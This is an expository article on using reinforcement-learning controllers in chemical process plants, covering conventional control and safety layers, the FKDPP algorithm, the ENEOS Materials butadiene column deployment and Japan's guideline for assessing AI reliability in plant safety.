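# Operator oversight and bounded setpoints in reinforcement-learning control of chemical and process plants

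## How a process plant is controlled and where a learned controller fits

Process control means continuously adjusting an industrial plant to keep its temperatures, pressures, liquid levels, flows and product quality where its operators want them. Refineries, chemical works, power-station boilers and the cooling systems of large buildings all need it. Automatic controllers of a type used for about a century make most of the adjustments, and people step in where those controllers perform poorly. In recent years, a few plant owners have used controllers trained by reinforcement learning (RL) for part of this work. RL is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward.

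Training produces a policy, a rule that turns plant measurements into control actions. The policy is often a neural network, and an engineer cannot check it by reading it through, as they could with ordinary control logic. Owners who run such policies on live equipment have generally limited what the policy can output, let operators approve or overrule it, and kept the plant's existing alarms and shutdown systems in force, without proving the policy safe. How much protection this gives depends on what the existing systems do. A distillation column has nearly all of these systems.

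### One column and its controls

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) describes one that separates methanol from water. A reboiler at the foot of the column heats the liquid. The vapour rises through a series of stages and becomes richer in methanol, which boils at a lower temperature than water. At the top the vapour condenses, and part of the liquid, called the reflux, runs back down and cools the column. Methanol leaves at the top and water at the bottom.

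Thermometers, flowmeters and pressure gauges give their readings at once. Measuring purity usually takes a sample and a laboratory analysis, so operators infer it from temperature in the meantime. At constant pressure, a cooler top of the column means purer methanol and a hotter bottom means purer water. When the temperatures drift, the operator adjusts a valve to change the heating or the reflux.

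The lowest layer of automation does the same thing for one measurement and one valve. Suppose the operator wants the bottom of the column at 99 °C. That target is the setpoint. A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) subtracts the measured temperature from the setpoint to get an error, e, and calculates the steam valve's opening, u:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The first term responds to the present error. The second responds to the accumulated error, and so removes a small offset that would otherwise persist. The third responds to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants. The controller directly changes the valve opening, which is called the manipulated variable. Kubosawa and colleagues point out that the only model of the column in such a loop is the assumption that moving the valve one way moves the measurement in a known direction.

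That is enough for most loops on most days. In a release about a field test with the chemical company JSR, Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, lists exceptions such as frequent changes of target and several disturbances at once, for example weather and changing feed composition. The company adds that even on automated plants, experienced operators have to suspend automatic control when rain suddenly cools the equipment. Yokogawa sells a remedy for this, but the complaint is familiar in the industry.

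Loops on the same column also disturb one another. More steam raises the bottom temperature, but also the vapour flow and the load on the condenser. Advanced process control (APC) sits above the PID loops and coordinates them. Its best-known form, model predictive control (MPC), uses a mathematical model of the column to predict the next N time steps for different sequences of moves, then chooses the sequence that minimises an objective function. It sends the first move to the PID loops as new setpoints and repeats the calculation at the next step. Good prediction lets the plant run closer to its limits, but the model fits some conditions better than others. Yokogawa says APC copes poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in feed composition and changes to machinery.

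The distributed control system (DCS) consists of the plant's main control computers and the operators' screens. It runs the control loops, displays the readings, accepts the setpoints operators type in, and records operating data in a database called a historian. A learned controller normally connects to the plant through the DCS too.

### Alarms, interlocks and relief valves

All the layers so far exist to keep the column producing. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes in its guidance on control systems that companies install process control mainly for economic reasons. A second group of layers exists for when control fails.

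If the column's condenser loses its cooling water, vapour keeps rising but cannot condense, so the pressure climbs. The ordinary pressure loop may hold it for a while. If it does not, an alarm sounds at a level set below the dangerous one, and an operator has to notice it, work out the cause and cut the steam. If the pressure still rises, fixed logic shuts off the steam without operator action. If that also fails, a relief valve, which needs no computer or electricity, opens under the pressure itself and releases the vapour, usually to a flare or a collection system.

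HSE separates two kinds of fixed logic that plant staff often lump together. A trip detects that the plant has passed a set limit and brings it to a safe state, after which someone normally has to reset the trip. An interlock in the strict sense blocks operator or control-system actions that could start a hazard, and releases by itself once conditions allow. A table of protection layers from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) uses "interlocks" for safety functions in general. In this broader sense, which is common, an interlock is fixed logic that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a measured condition is met.

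Where the consequences are serious, the protective logic belongs in a safety instrumented system (SIS), which has its own sensors, logic and valves. Engineers first analyse what could go wrong on the column, how often and how badly. They then estimate how much each protective function has to reduce the risk and assign the function a safety integrity level (SIL). The international standard IEC 61508 grades these levels from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, and each step up requires a roughly tenfold lower chance of failure. The grade covers the whole function, from the sensor to the valve, and depends on regular testing. HSE warns that the valve and its actuator are frequently the least reliable part of a trip, and that a valve chosen for control may not be able to isolate a line properly.

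Plants keep these systems separate from normal control because a control failure is one of the things they protect against. If a level sensor at the foot of the column sticks at "normal", the PID loop that reads it lets the column fill. If the high-level trip reads the same sensor, the fault disables the trip too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Separate sensors, separate logic and sometimes a different technology make it less likely. HSE therefore tells assessors to count control system failure among the events that start a hazard, and to give the control system no credit for reducing the risk. The AIChE table lists the basic control system as a possible protection layer, but gives it less credit than a relief valve. Under either approach, a more capable controller does not justify a smaller SIS.

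Technically separate layers of protection can still fail together. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon*, a bulletin for plant staff, describes an accident at a site that handled a slurry prone to solidifying. Pressure control was in manual, which let the operator use extra pressure to move the slurry. The high-pressure interlock was bypassed, and staff had disabled the relief valves because they leaked. The accident caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. The same people, under the same pressure to keep producing, had taken all three devices out of use. HSE lists shared management and maintenance among the links between layers that a company must examine.

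### Reinforcement learning in plant terms

RL describes control as a repeated exchange between a controller and a plant. At each step the controller receives the state, which for the column might be its temperatures, flows and valve positions. It chooses an action, such as a change in steam flow. The plant moves to a new state, and a formula written by the designers returns a number, the reward. For a column, the formula might add points for on-specification product and subtract them for steam. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected value of

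r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead carries about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. This lets RL learn actions that cost something now and pay off hours later, such as filling a heat store while electricity is cheap.

Model predictive control (MPC) has a similar aim to reinforcement learning (RL), but it solves an optimisation problem at every step, looking N steps ahead. RL does nearly all its computing during training and afterwards only evaluates the policy, which makes it fast in use and, in principle, free of the fixed horizon. MPC is better suited to enforcing safety limits, because it includes limits such as "pressure below this value" as explicit conditions on its solution. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) compare the two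 approaches in a table in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*. They call constraint handling "straightforward" for MPC-type methods and "immature" for RL, especially where the limit applies to a plant condition rather than the controller's own output.

Designers often put such limits into the reward instead. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that ran a real heating network at the ETA Research Factory, a test site of the Technical University of Darmstadt. Its reward combined the costs of electricity, gas and maintenance with penalties for temperature deviations, frequent switching and short running times. The designers had to decide how many euros a degree of deviation was worth, using the existing rule-based controller as a guide. A penalty discourages a breach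 without forbidding it, so the policy with the highest reward may sometimes break the limit if the savings are large enough.

### Why training happens away from the plant

A new policy usually starts by choosing actions more or less at random. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) notes that learning from such a start on an industrial plant would take a prohibitive amount of data. It would also be dangerous, because a program that learns by trial has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) calls offline learning "absolutely required" for both reasons.

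Most projects therefore train on a simulator, a program that calculates how the plant would respond. Many chemical companies already own one for teaching operators to handle start-ups and emergencies. A simulator can also produce situations that seldom occur in a real plant. Kubosawa and colleagues describe domain randomisation, in which developers randomly vary conditions such as air temperature and feed composition during training, so that the policy learns from more than one version of the plant before it is used on the real one.

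The drawback of training in a simulator is that it differs from the plant. Lademann and colleagues report that their calibrated model of the heating network missed the measured electrical energy by 6% and the gas by 5% over two days. Several fitted values were also at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that the model or the measurements still contained an error. The policy ran stably on the real network but performed markedly worse than in simulation. Plants also change as equipment wears and owners add units, so a simulator that was accurate at the start may need rebuilding. Because of such mismatches, a policy that respects every limit in the simulator may also break one on the plant.

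The program can also learn from the historian's records of past operation without experimenting, an approach called offline RL. These records show what operators and existing controllers did, but contain little about what other actions would have caused. Lawrence and colleagues note that an algorithm learning this way still needs live exploration unless its designers constrain the policy. In practice, that tends to mean keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Developers can also use the records to train the policy to imitate the existing controller, then improve it on a simulator.

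### Three ways to connect a policy

The 2022 Yokogawa release distinguishes three uses of a trained policy, which differ in what comes between the policy's output and the valve.

The most cautious way to use a learned controller is advisory mode, in which the policy proposes a setpoint and an operator decides whether to enter it. Kubosawa and Onishi, who work at the electronics company NEC, and Tsuruoka had earlier tested a similar guidance system on the methanol column that Mitsui Chemicals keeps for training its staff. An operator specified a target purity, and the system supplied an operating plan and corrected it as conditions changed. The experimenters sprayed the column with water to imitate heavy rain, and the group reported that the operation still went as planned.

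In the next arrangement, the policy enters setpoints into existing loops by itself, a job that an operator or an APC program would otherwise do. The PID loops still move the valves and absorb fast disturbances. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) calls this level setpoint scheduling and places it above regulatory control, the level of the PID loops. In the Darmstadt heating network, for example, the policy decided every three minutes which units to run and at what temperature setting, while local controllers continued to sequence the pumps and valves.

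The third use is direct control, in which the policy sets the manipulated variable with no PID loop between it and the valve. Yokogawa recommends this for parts of a plant that neither PID nor APC can automate, where operators had been working out valve openings and typing them in. The JSR field test used direct control, and Yokogawa (2023) later announced that ENEOS Materials had officially adopted the technology at a chemical plant.

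Setpoint entry and direct control are both closed-loop modes, because the controller's output reaches the plant without a person approving each action. HSE's guidance says that the use of a "learning system for direct process control should be considered novel" and calls for an adequate assessment of the risks. The guidance is undated, but it still describes parts of IEC 61508 as drafts, so the warning is much older than current RL controllers.

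### Four safeguards, and what a proof would add

Owners have relied on four main safeguards, usually several at a time.

- **Operator approval.** A person sees each recommended value and decides whether it goes to the plant.
- **Output bounds.** Fixed limits restrict the values, or the rate of change, that the policy may send.
- **Override with fallback.** An operator or a piece of fixed logic disconnects the policy, and conventional control takes over.
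- **Independent interlocks.** Protective logic outside the normal control system blocks an action or shuts equipment down, whatever issued the command.

The Darmstadt network had two of these. Its designers gave the policy three choices for each of four pieces of equipment (for the boiler, off or one of two fixed temperature settings), which makes 81 combinations. Another rule set a minimum running time of three hours for the two combined heat and power units. In production mode, if the temperature in the middle of a storage tank left the range from 45 °C to 85 °C, the old rule-based controller took over from the policy until the temperature returned to that range. This fallback ran in the building automation system, which also handled ordinary control, so it would not count as an independent interlock.

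None of this amounts to a learned-policy guarantee, which is a mathematical proof, under stated assumptions, that the policy keeps the plant within safe states. Bloor and colleagues write this requirement as P[xₜ ∈ Xₜ] ≥ 1 − δₜ, meaning that at every time t, the plant's state x must lie in the permitted set X with at least a chosen probability. Standard RL does not guarantee this. They note that even constrained RL typically satisfies its constraints only on average, so a policy can meet this standard and still breach the limit on some runs.

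Researchers have proposed several ways to make learned controllers safer. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) lists designs based on Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that must keep falling for the plant to settle. It also cites a method that trains the policy against limits stricter than the real ones, with a margin large enough to give safety with high probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) draws on MPC, whose explicit model can account for uncertainty. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) focuses on a single decision, whether to approve a finished controller for a specified range of operating stresses or stay with PID or MPC. It places a statistical bound on the chance of approving wrongly. Each result holds only to the extent that its assumptions about the plant are correct.

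A guarantee would cover every action the policy might take under those assumptions, and each of the four safeguards covers something narrower. With operator approval, a person judges the recommendation on the screen and may judge it wrongly. Output bounds hold for any policy, even a random one, but they limit only commands, and a series of permitted commands can still fill a column or overheat a tank. Override with fallback begins only after someone or something has detected trouble, and it works only if the conventional controller can recover from the state the policy left the plant in. Independent interlocks act on the hazards that engineers foresaw, usually by stopping production, and they do not prevent a policy from repeatedly driving the column towards the trip point. HSE requires designers to consider this last case for any controller, and the controller's failures must not trigger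 the protective system more often than that system's designers assumed.

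## A butadiene column at ENEOS Materials run by reinforcement learning

The JSR field test took place in Yokkaichi, central Japan, on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR sold this business to the ENEOS group in April 2022, shortly after the first test, and the plant now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Since January 2022, except during maintenance shutdowns, a learned policy has set two of the column's valves without an operator approving each move. This is direct control, which HSE describes as novel in its guidance.

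### The column and its two valves

Butadiene and the hydrocarbons mixed with it boil at nearly the same temperature, so the column separates them well only if its heat supply and liquid level stay steady. The heat comes from boiler steam, which is expensive, and from waste heat elsewhere in the plant, which is cheap but varies. Rain and daily temperature swings also disturb the column, as Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

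Before the project, operators adjusted the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 account of a talk by the plant's owner. They were trying to hold the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, but extra heat boils off liquid and lowers the level. A PID loop has no term for the price of steam. APC can account for costs, but staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story, said that the plant had failed to automate the valves with either the DCS or APC. The companies have not explained why the APC attempt failed, so outsiders cannot judge whether a better model would have worked.

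Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said at a Yokogawa conference that the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they worked. It looked instead for a process that still needed frequent operator action, had useful data and offered a worthwhile gain in stability, quality and energy. Choosing the column also helped with safety, although Sakura did not give that as a reason. The column changed slowly enough for a person to control it with one adjustment every 15 minutes, and if the policy failed, operators could go back to controlling it themselves, as they had been doing daily.

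In 2020 Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa, the vendor, wanted to show that a learned policy could run part of a real plant, and he proposed a test to Masataka Masutani, who headed production engineering at the JSR business. The two had served together on the committee that wrote a guideline on the reliability of AI in plant safety for Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI also subsidised the test. Work began that August under pandemic restrictions, and the Yokogawa engineers and the plant team met only online until the final debriefing.

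### How the algorithm learns

Yokogawa trained the policy with Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an algorithm it developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST) in 2018. Dynamic policy programming is the basic learning rule. The kernel part lets that rule handle many measurements, and the factorial part lets it handle many valves.

Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, set out the basic rule. An RL program estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state, and because it works from limited samples, the estimates contain errors. If the program switches at once to whatever action looks best, it may be acting on an error. It then collects its next samples somewhere it knows even less about, and learning can go badly wrong. Dynamic policy programming slows the switching by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

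r(x,a) − (1/η) · log[π(a|x) / π̄(a|x)]

Here r(x,a) is the reward for action a in state x, π(a|x) is the probability that the new policy chooses that action, and π̄(a|x) is the same probability under the old policy. The designer picks the positive constant η. The average of the logarithm over the new policy's actions is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, between the two policies. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as they become more different.

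This problem has an exact solution. The new probability of an action is the old one multiplied by exp(η × predicted return), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a policy opens a valve slightly, holds it or closes it slightly, each with probability one third, and the predicted return from opening is one point higher than from the other two. With η = 1, the probability of opening rises to 58%. With η = 0.1, which makes the penalty ten times larger, it rises only to 36%. The new policy then becomes the baseline, and the calculation repeats.

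Azar and colleagues merge these steps into one update of a score Ψ(x,a), the program's preference for action a in state x:

Ψₙₑw(x,a) = Ψ(x,a) + r(x,a) + γ·E[m(x′)] − m(x)

The term m(x) is the average preference in the present state, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each action. E[m(x′)] is the expected value of that average in the next state, and γ is the discount factor from the reward formula. An action's preference rises if its reward plus the discounted expected average for the next state exceeds the present average, and falls if the sum is lower. The policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(ηΨ).

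Dynamic policy programming adds each update to a running total, so random errors from successive rounds partly cancel. Its proven limit on lost performance depends on the average error, whereas the limit for the standard methods that Azar and colleagues use for comparison depends on the largest error in any round. This is useful when samples are scarce, provided the errors are random, because an error that recurs in the same direction every round does not cancel. The analysis also takes the training process as given, so it does not cover differences between a simulator and the real column.

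For the exact version, with a finite list of states and actions and no estimation error, they prove that after k rounds the policy falls short of the best possible expected return by at most

2γ(4Vₘₐₓ + log(L)/η) / ((1 − γ)²(k + 1))

where L is the number of actions and Vₘₐₓ is the largest discounted total reward the problem allows. The bound shrinks towards zero as training continues, but slowly. With γ at 0.99 and k at 30, it is more than 2,500 times Vₘₐₓ, while the real shortfall can never exceed twice Vₘₐₓ. The theorem therefore shows that the method converges eventually, without showing that a policy is good after a short training run.

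The exact version stores a separate score for every state and action, which is impossible on a plant. Thirty-two measurements, each divided into only ten levels, would already give 10³² states. Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, a doctoral thesis at NAIST, replaced the table with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are. The program keeps a selection of the situations it has met, written z₁, z₂ and so on, and calculates the preference for a new one, z, as a weighted sum of its similarities to them:

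Ψ(z) ≈ α₁k(z,z₁) + α₂k(z,z₂) + …

The amount of calculation now depends on how many samples the program keeps. The estimate is reliable only near situations the program has already sampled. The penalty on policy change helps because a policy that changes gradually collects its next samples close to the previous ones. Cui tested the combination on a robot hand driven by artificial muscles, with a 32-dimensional state and 625 possible actions. The hand learned to unscrew a bottle cap with a limited number of samples.

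The remaining obstacle was the large number of possible actions. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations, four have 625 and ten have almost ten million. A factorial policy chooses the move for each valve, or group of valves, separately, based on the same plant state. Choosing separately for each of ten valves takes 50 scores in each state instead of almost ten million. However, each part of the policy learns while the others are changing, which makes it harder to tell which move led to the reward.

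In its 2022 release, Yokogawa cites two papers on FKDPP, a 2018 conference paper and a 2020 journal article. Both concern a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate monomer, an ingredient of glues and paints. Lawrence and colleagues class a version called factorial fast-food dynamic policy programming as model-free, meaning it learns from trials without building its own equations for the plant. "Fast-food" is a quick way to approximate a kernel with a fixed number of random features, so the amount of calculation does not keep growing with the number of samples. In 2019, Yokogawa tried FKDPP on a training rig of three water tanks, where it had to hold the level in the lowest tank while a device disturbed the flow.

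The Yokkaichi column has only two valves, so factoring saves little there. The column is therefore not a test of factoring, the part of FKDPP designed for whole plants.

Yokogawa often mentions that FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials. Hasegawa gives that figure for the Yokkaichi method but doesn't define a trial. The figure probably excludes the effort of getting the algorithm to work. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a 2022 follow-up on the simulated vinyl acetate plant, notes that much of the time spent setting up RL in practice goes to adjusting the algorithm's own parameters by trial and error. It proposes a method that keeps improving the policy even when those parameters are poorly chosen.

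### What the penalty does not limit

FKDPP penalises large policy changes, which makes training more stable but does not keep the column's level, temperature or pressure within any range.

The penalty measures the distance between two policies, but a small distance can have large physical effects. Suppose the liquid at the bottom of a column equals one hour of normal outflow, and one policy keeps inflow and outflow balanced. A second policy that draws off 1% too much will drain that liquid in about 100 hours unless it reacts to the falling level. It may differ from the first only in choosing a slightly wider valve opening slightly more often. The baseline also moves every round, so many small changes can add up to a final policy far from the original. Staying close to the original doesn't make the final policy safe if the original was unsafe.

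The penalty keeps each new version of the policy close to the previous one, so it has no effect once training ends and the policy is fixed. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant interviewed for Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), says the company trains its policies on a separate system. A small program then runs the finished policy and exchanges data with the DCS through OPC, a standard interface for industrial data.

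The performance theorem does not fill this gap either. It limits lost reward, but the best policy under a given reward may still let the level swing if that reward penalizes swings too lightly. When ENEOS Materials adopted the policy, Takamitsu Matsubara, the NAIST professor who helped develop FKDPP, said that reward design was the key to RL. Neither company has published the reward for this column.

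Gopalakrishnan says the designers also give the policy boundaries during training. He first describes these as lines it "cannot cross", then explains that the policy receives a "punishment" as it moves away from the desired outcome and learns to correct itself. The boundaries are therefore penalties in the reward, as in the Darmstadt network, and any firm limit at Yokkaichi had to come from the rules and equipment around the finished policy.

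### From the simulator to the valves

The project had four stages, and each gave the policy more influence over the plant. Yokogawa and JSR first built a model of the column on OmegaLand, simulation software from a Yokogawa subsidiary. Yokogawa says in the 2022 release that the model was based on the plant's design information, while Control Global mentions actual plant data. The project may have used both. FKDPP learned by trial and error on this model.

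According to Gopalakrishnan, one of FKDPP's strengths is that it does not depend too heavily on an accurate simulator. None of the accounts of the column gives the simulator's error or compares the policy's performance on the simulator with its performance on the plant. Lademann and colleagues published both for the Darmstadt heating network.

Engineers next checked the policy against data from the real column. They used past records to check whether its output was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They used live readings to check whether product quality stayed within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they retrained it.

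Testing a policy on past records can reveal absurd proposals, but it cannot show how the column would have responded to the policy's actions. If operators opened a valve that the policy would have closed, the team has to rely on the simulator or on judgement to estimate the effect of closing it.

In the third stage, operators spent six months reviewing each valve setting the policy recommended and typing the ones they accepted into the DCS. This was advisory mode, although the policy recommended valve openings rather than setpoints for PID loops. Sakura said the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the policy.

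During six months on a live column, the policy was exposed to weather and feed changes that the simulator may have missed. But this period tested only the recommendations that operators accepted, and the ones they rejected were the most likely to differ from normal practice. In closed-loop mode, the policy could carry out those rejected actions as long as they stayed within its limits. The companies have not published what share of recommendations operators rejected, or why.

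Before closed-loop control began, plant staff checked how the policy connected with the alarms and safety systems. JSR was responsible for judging safety and determining which safety systems a plant needs before introducing such a controller. The two companies also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

The arrangement for closed-loop operation included several of the safeguards described earlier:

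- Rule-based limits restricted the policy.
- The DCS alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks and the plant's other safety systems.
- An operator could switch the policy off and return to ordinary DCS operation.

According to Control Global, Sakura stressed that the company had never relied on the policy alone to keep the column safe. Operator approval had ended with the previous stage.

The published descriptions are least precise about the interlocks. A footnote to the 2022 release defines an interlock as a mechanism that prevents a start-up until certain conditions hold, which is closer to HSE's strict sense than to an automatic shutdown. Yokogawa also says in the release that the control system works with emergency shutdown devices and fire protection, and can work with an SIS. The plant's staff also mentioned "safety instrumentation". The column therefore seems to have had independent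 protection, but Yokogawa does not name the trips that would act if the policy filled, emptied or overheated it, and the accounts do not give a SIL for any of them.

### Thirty-five days in early 2022

The policy took control on 17 January 2022. The companies had agreed that success required at least 30 days entirely under the policy's control before a scheduled maintenance shutdown. The policy ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, until the shutdown began on 21 February. At their earlier pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of valve adjustments in that time.

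The companies say that all the butadiene the column made during the run met the standard for shipment, despite rain, snow and sudden temperature changes, and that customers received it. Sakura says that nobody took over manually. The 2022 release is slightly more guarded, saying that "basically, no human intervention was required".

Hasegawa writes that before the project, the column already made acceptable product most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets. He does not say how many upsets occurred in a typical 35 days, so the clean run could be a clear improvement or close to normal. The later discussion of output bounds and interlocks covers the separate statistical question of how much safety a run of this length can prove.

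In an interview for Yokogawa's customer story, a member of the plant's production team recalled that operators called his mobile phone several times during those weeks to ask if they could stop the AI. He said they were nervous because it did things with the valves that had not occurred to them, but that they have since become comfortable with it. The press releases do not mention the calls.

These calls came after the six months of manual entry, which had not prepared the operators for everything the policy would do once it no longer needed their approval. According to the companies, the operators could switch it off, yet some of them asked first. Their reasons are not given in the interview. Uncertainty about the rules or about what the policy was going to do would be enough to explain the calls, but the success criterion may also have discouraged them, since stopping the policy before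 day 30 would have failed the test. It is also unclear what the person who took the calls told them.

Other statements in the same interview are much more confident. Asked whether the team had worried about AI controlling a real plant, one member replied, "We had no worries at all," and explained that the plant had safety instrumentation and could return to DCS operation. Another put the policy's reliability at 100%. The staff also saw its strange valve movements as an advantage, since a person cannot work both valves at once and operators might learn something by watching. However, an operator on shift cannot easily tell a clever unfamiliar move from a mistaken one until the level responds.

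### The policy since April 2022

After the shutdown, the policy went back into use, and the field test continued for about another year. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials announced the policy's formal adoption on 30 March 2023. In their release, they said the policy had kept the liquid level stable and maximised the use of waste heat as outdoor temperatures changed by about 40 °C between winter and summer, and they reported no problems in that period.

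The two Yokogawa accounts differ on which policy produced these results. In the 2023 release, Yokogawa lists as an advantage that "the same AI control model" could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. Matsubara, quoted in the release, takes this as a sign of robustness. In the customer story, Yokogawa says that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after engineers had revised it using data from the first run. The company may have used "the same model" loosely to mean the same design with adjustments. But if the revision was substantial, there is little evidence that the original policy coped with a changed plant.

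The difference also matters for safety, because engineers could not have given the revised policy another six months of manual entry before it took control. The first run ended on 21 February and the new version started in April, so they had at most ten weeks to apply lessons from that run, and the column was shut down for part of that time. They may well have repeated the simulator and data checks, but the published accounts do not describe how they approved the change. The staff later said that they were building another version and could return to the current one if the new one did not work.

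The best-known result is a 40% reduction in steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions, compared with manual control. According to a footnote to the 2023 release, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the steam the column consumed. If it had been a quarter of the total, for example, the column as a whole would have saved 10%. *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations* (van der Bijl, 2023), a later conference abstract by a Yokogawa presenter, reports a 40% cut in steam consumption without this restriction, as does the later customer story.

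Gopalakrishnan says that the customer calculated and approved the saving, so it is more than a vendor's estimate. However, the companies have not published the steam measurements behind it. They also compare the policy only with people working the valves by hand. A comparison with a new APC design would show how much of the gain required RL and how much any working automation could have delivered.

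Plant staff described the level control more modestly, saying that they used a policy that "operates in the plus/minus 5% range for the target level". They hoped to reduce this to about ±2%, which would lighten the operators' work further. They did not say whether the percentage is of the target or of the level gauge's full range, or how often the level went outside it. The band also doesn't show where the alarms and trips are set. A column that stays within 5% of target is much closer to danger if the high-level alarm is 6% above target than if it is 30% above.

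By September 2026 the policy had been in use for more than four years. Sakura said it had run through regular shutdowns and maintenance without any "model-related problems". His wording does not rule out stops with other causes, such as a failed sensor, a lost connection or an operator's decision. In December 2025 Gopalakrishnan gave a figure of close to three years, which is consistent with this if he was counting from formal adoption.

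ENEOS Materials has kept using this policy through four years of ordinary production, with manual control available throughout, which suggests that its staff find it useful and manageable. This is better evidence of the policy's value than the first 35 days, because a company can put up with an awkward experiment for a month, especially if it is subsidised and will be publicised.

Expansion within the company has been slower. In 2022 Masutani promised to extend AI control to more operations, and the plant's staff later named the downstream polymerisation plant as a target they expected to be difficult. In late 2025 Gopalakrishnan said ENEOS Materials had started to look at other parts of the site. Sakura's 2026 talk still concerned the one column. Yokogawa has meanwhile taken FKDPP to other companies, including Aramco.

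### Who supplied the evidence

All the performance figures for the column come from the companies that built or own the system. Control Global labels its 2026 account as produced with support from Yokogawa, which also sponsored Control Global's coverage of the conference where Sakura spoke. Hasegawa wrote the 2023 article in Chemical Processing, and Gopalakrishnan gave the 2025 interview after the magazine had awarded FKDPP a prize. The trade press coverage therefore adds little independent support for the figures. The claim to a world first also began with Yokogawa, whose own survey in February 2022 found no earlier case of AI directly changing manipulated variables in a chemical plant. For the 2023 claim about formal adoption, Yokogawa cites a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics.

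ENEOS Materials has less reason than Yokogawa to promote the product, and its staff have described details that a sales department might have left out, such as the telephone calls and the ±5% band. But they are not neutral either, since the production team received a President's Award for the project and commented for a page on Yokogawa's website.

The companies have published enough to show how they introduced the policy, but too little for an outsider to judge how much each safeguard contributed. They do not give the numerical limits on the valves or say whether those limits apply to the openings, the rate of change or both, so outsiders cannot calculate how far the policy could push the column before an alarm or interlock acted. They also do not report how often the policy reached its limits, which makes it hard to tell how much of its four-year record is due to the policy itself and how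 much to the limits. Nor do they say how many times operators have stopped the policy since 2022, or how the column behaved when operators took back control of the valves.

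## Japan's guideline for judging AI in plant safety

The Yokkaichi column is one of seven worked cases that accompany *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), which Kobuchi and Masutani helped to write. Its publisher is the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, a joint body of METI, Japan's labour ministry and the Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA). The guideline sets out a procedure for deciding how much safety a plant may expect from a learned component, and how carefully the developers must then build and test it. A learned component is any software built by machine learning, such as an RL policy or a program that estimates corrosion from photographs of pipes.

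The council interviewed companies before writing the guideline. One plant owner said that without a way to assess reliability, it could use AI only on unimportant equipment, which might not need looking after anyway. A vendor complained that customers were hard to convince. The first edition came out in November 2020 and the second in March 2021. According to FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the second edition added the worked cases, answers to common questions and an explanation of how the procedure fits with established hazard studies. The best known of these studies is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team examines a plant by asking what would happen if, say, a flow were too high, too low or reversed.

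The guideline is not a regulation. FDMA sent its notice of the revision (2021) to prefectures and city fire departments as advice under the law on fire services. The council says that the guideline relaxes no legal duty and that plant owners remain responsible for giving their regulators any explanation they want.

The guideline covers only the danger from a misjudgment, meaning a wrong output from the learned component. It excludes failed hardware, conventional software, operating procedures and cyber security. The council acknowledges that a company could therefore follow every step and still have an unsafe plant. Each learned component needs a separate assessment at each plant where it runs. A company cannot claim extra reliability by having one learned component check another, because the council considers that too difficult to justify at present.

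The council assumes that learned components will sometimes be wrong, because their training data only sample reality. It therefore advises owners to stop requiring perfect accuracy and to combine the component with conventional protection, so that no safety function with strict requirements depends on it. Owners who run a policy without proving it safe follow the same reasoning, which the guideline turns into a graded procedure.

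### Correcting the output and protecting the plant

The procedure depends on a distinction between two kinds of conventional protection.

An external safety mechanism monitors the learned component's output and limits or overwrites it when it is out of range or conflicts with another system. The mechanism may be hardware or software, but it must run all the time, and engineers must be able to show that it is safe enough by the ordinary methods of IEC 61508 or IEC 61511, the corresponding standard for the process industries. If it is software, the council asks for special attention to its independence from the learned component.

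An independent safety-related system keeps the equipment safe whatever the learned component reads, calculates or sends. The council lists interlocks, emergency shutdown systems and alarm systems in this category, although an alarm protects the equipment only if someone responds to it.

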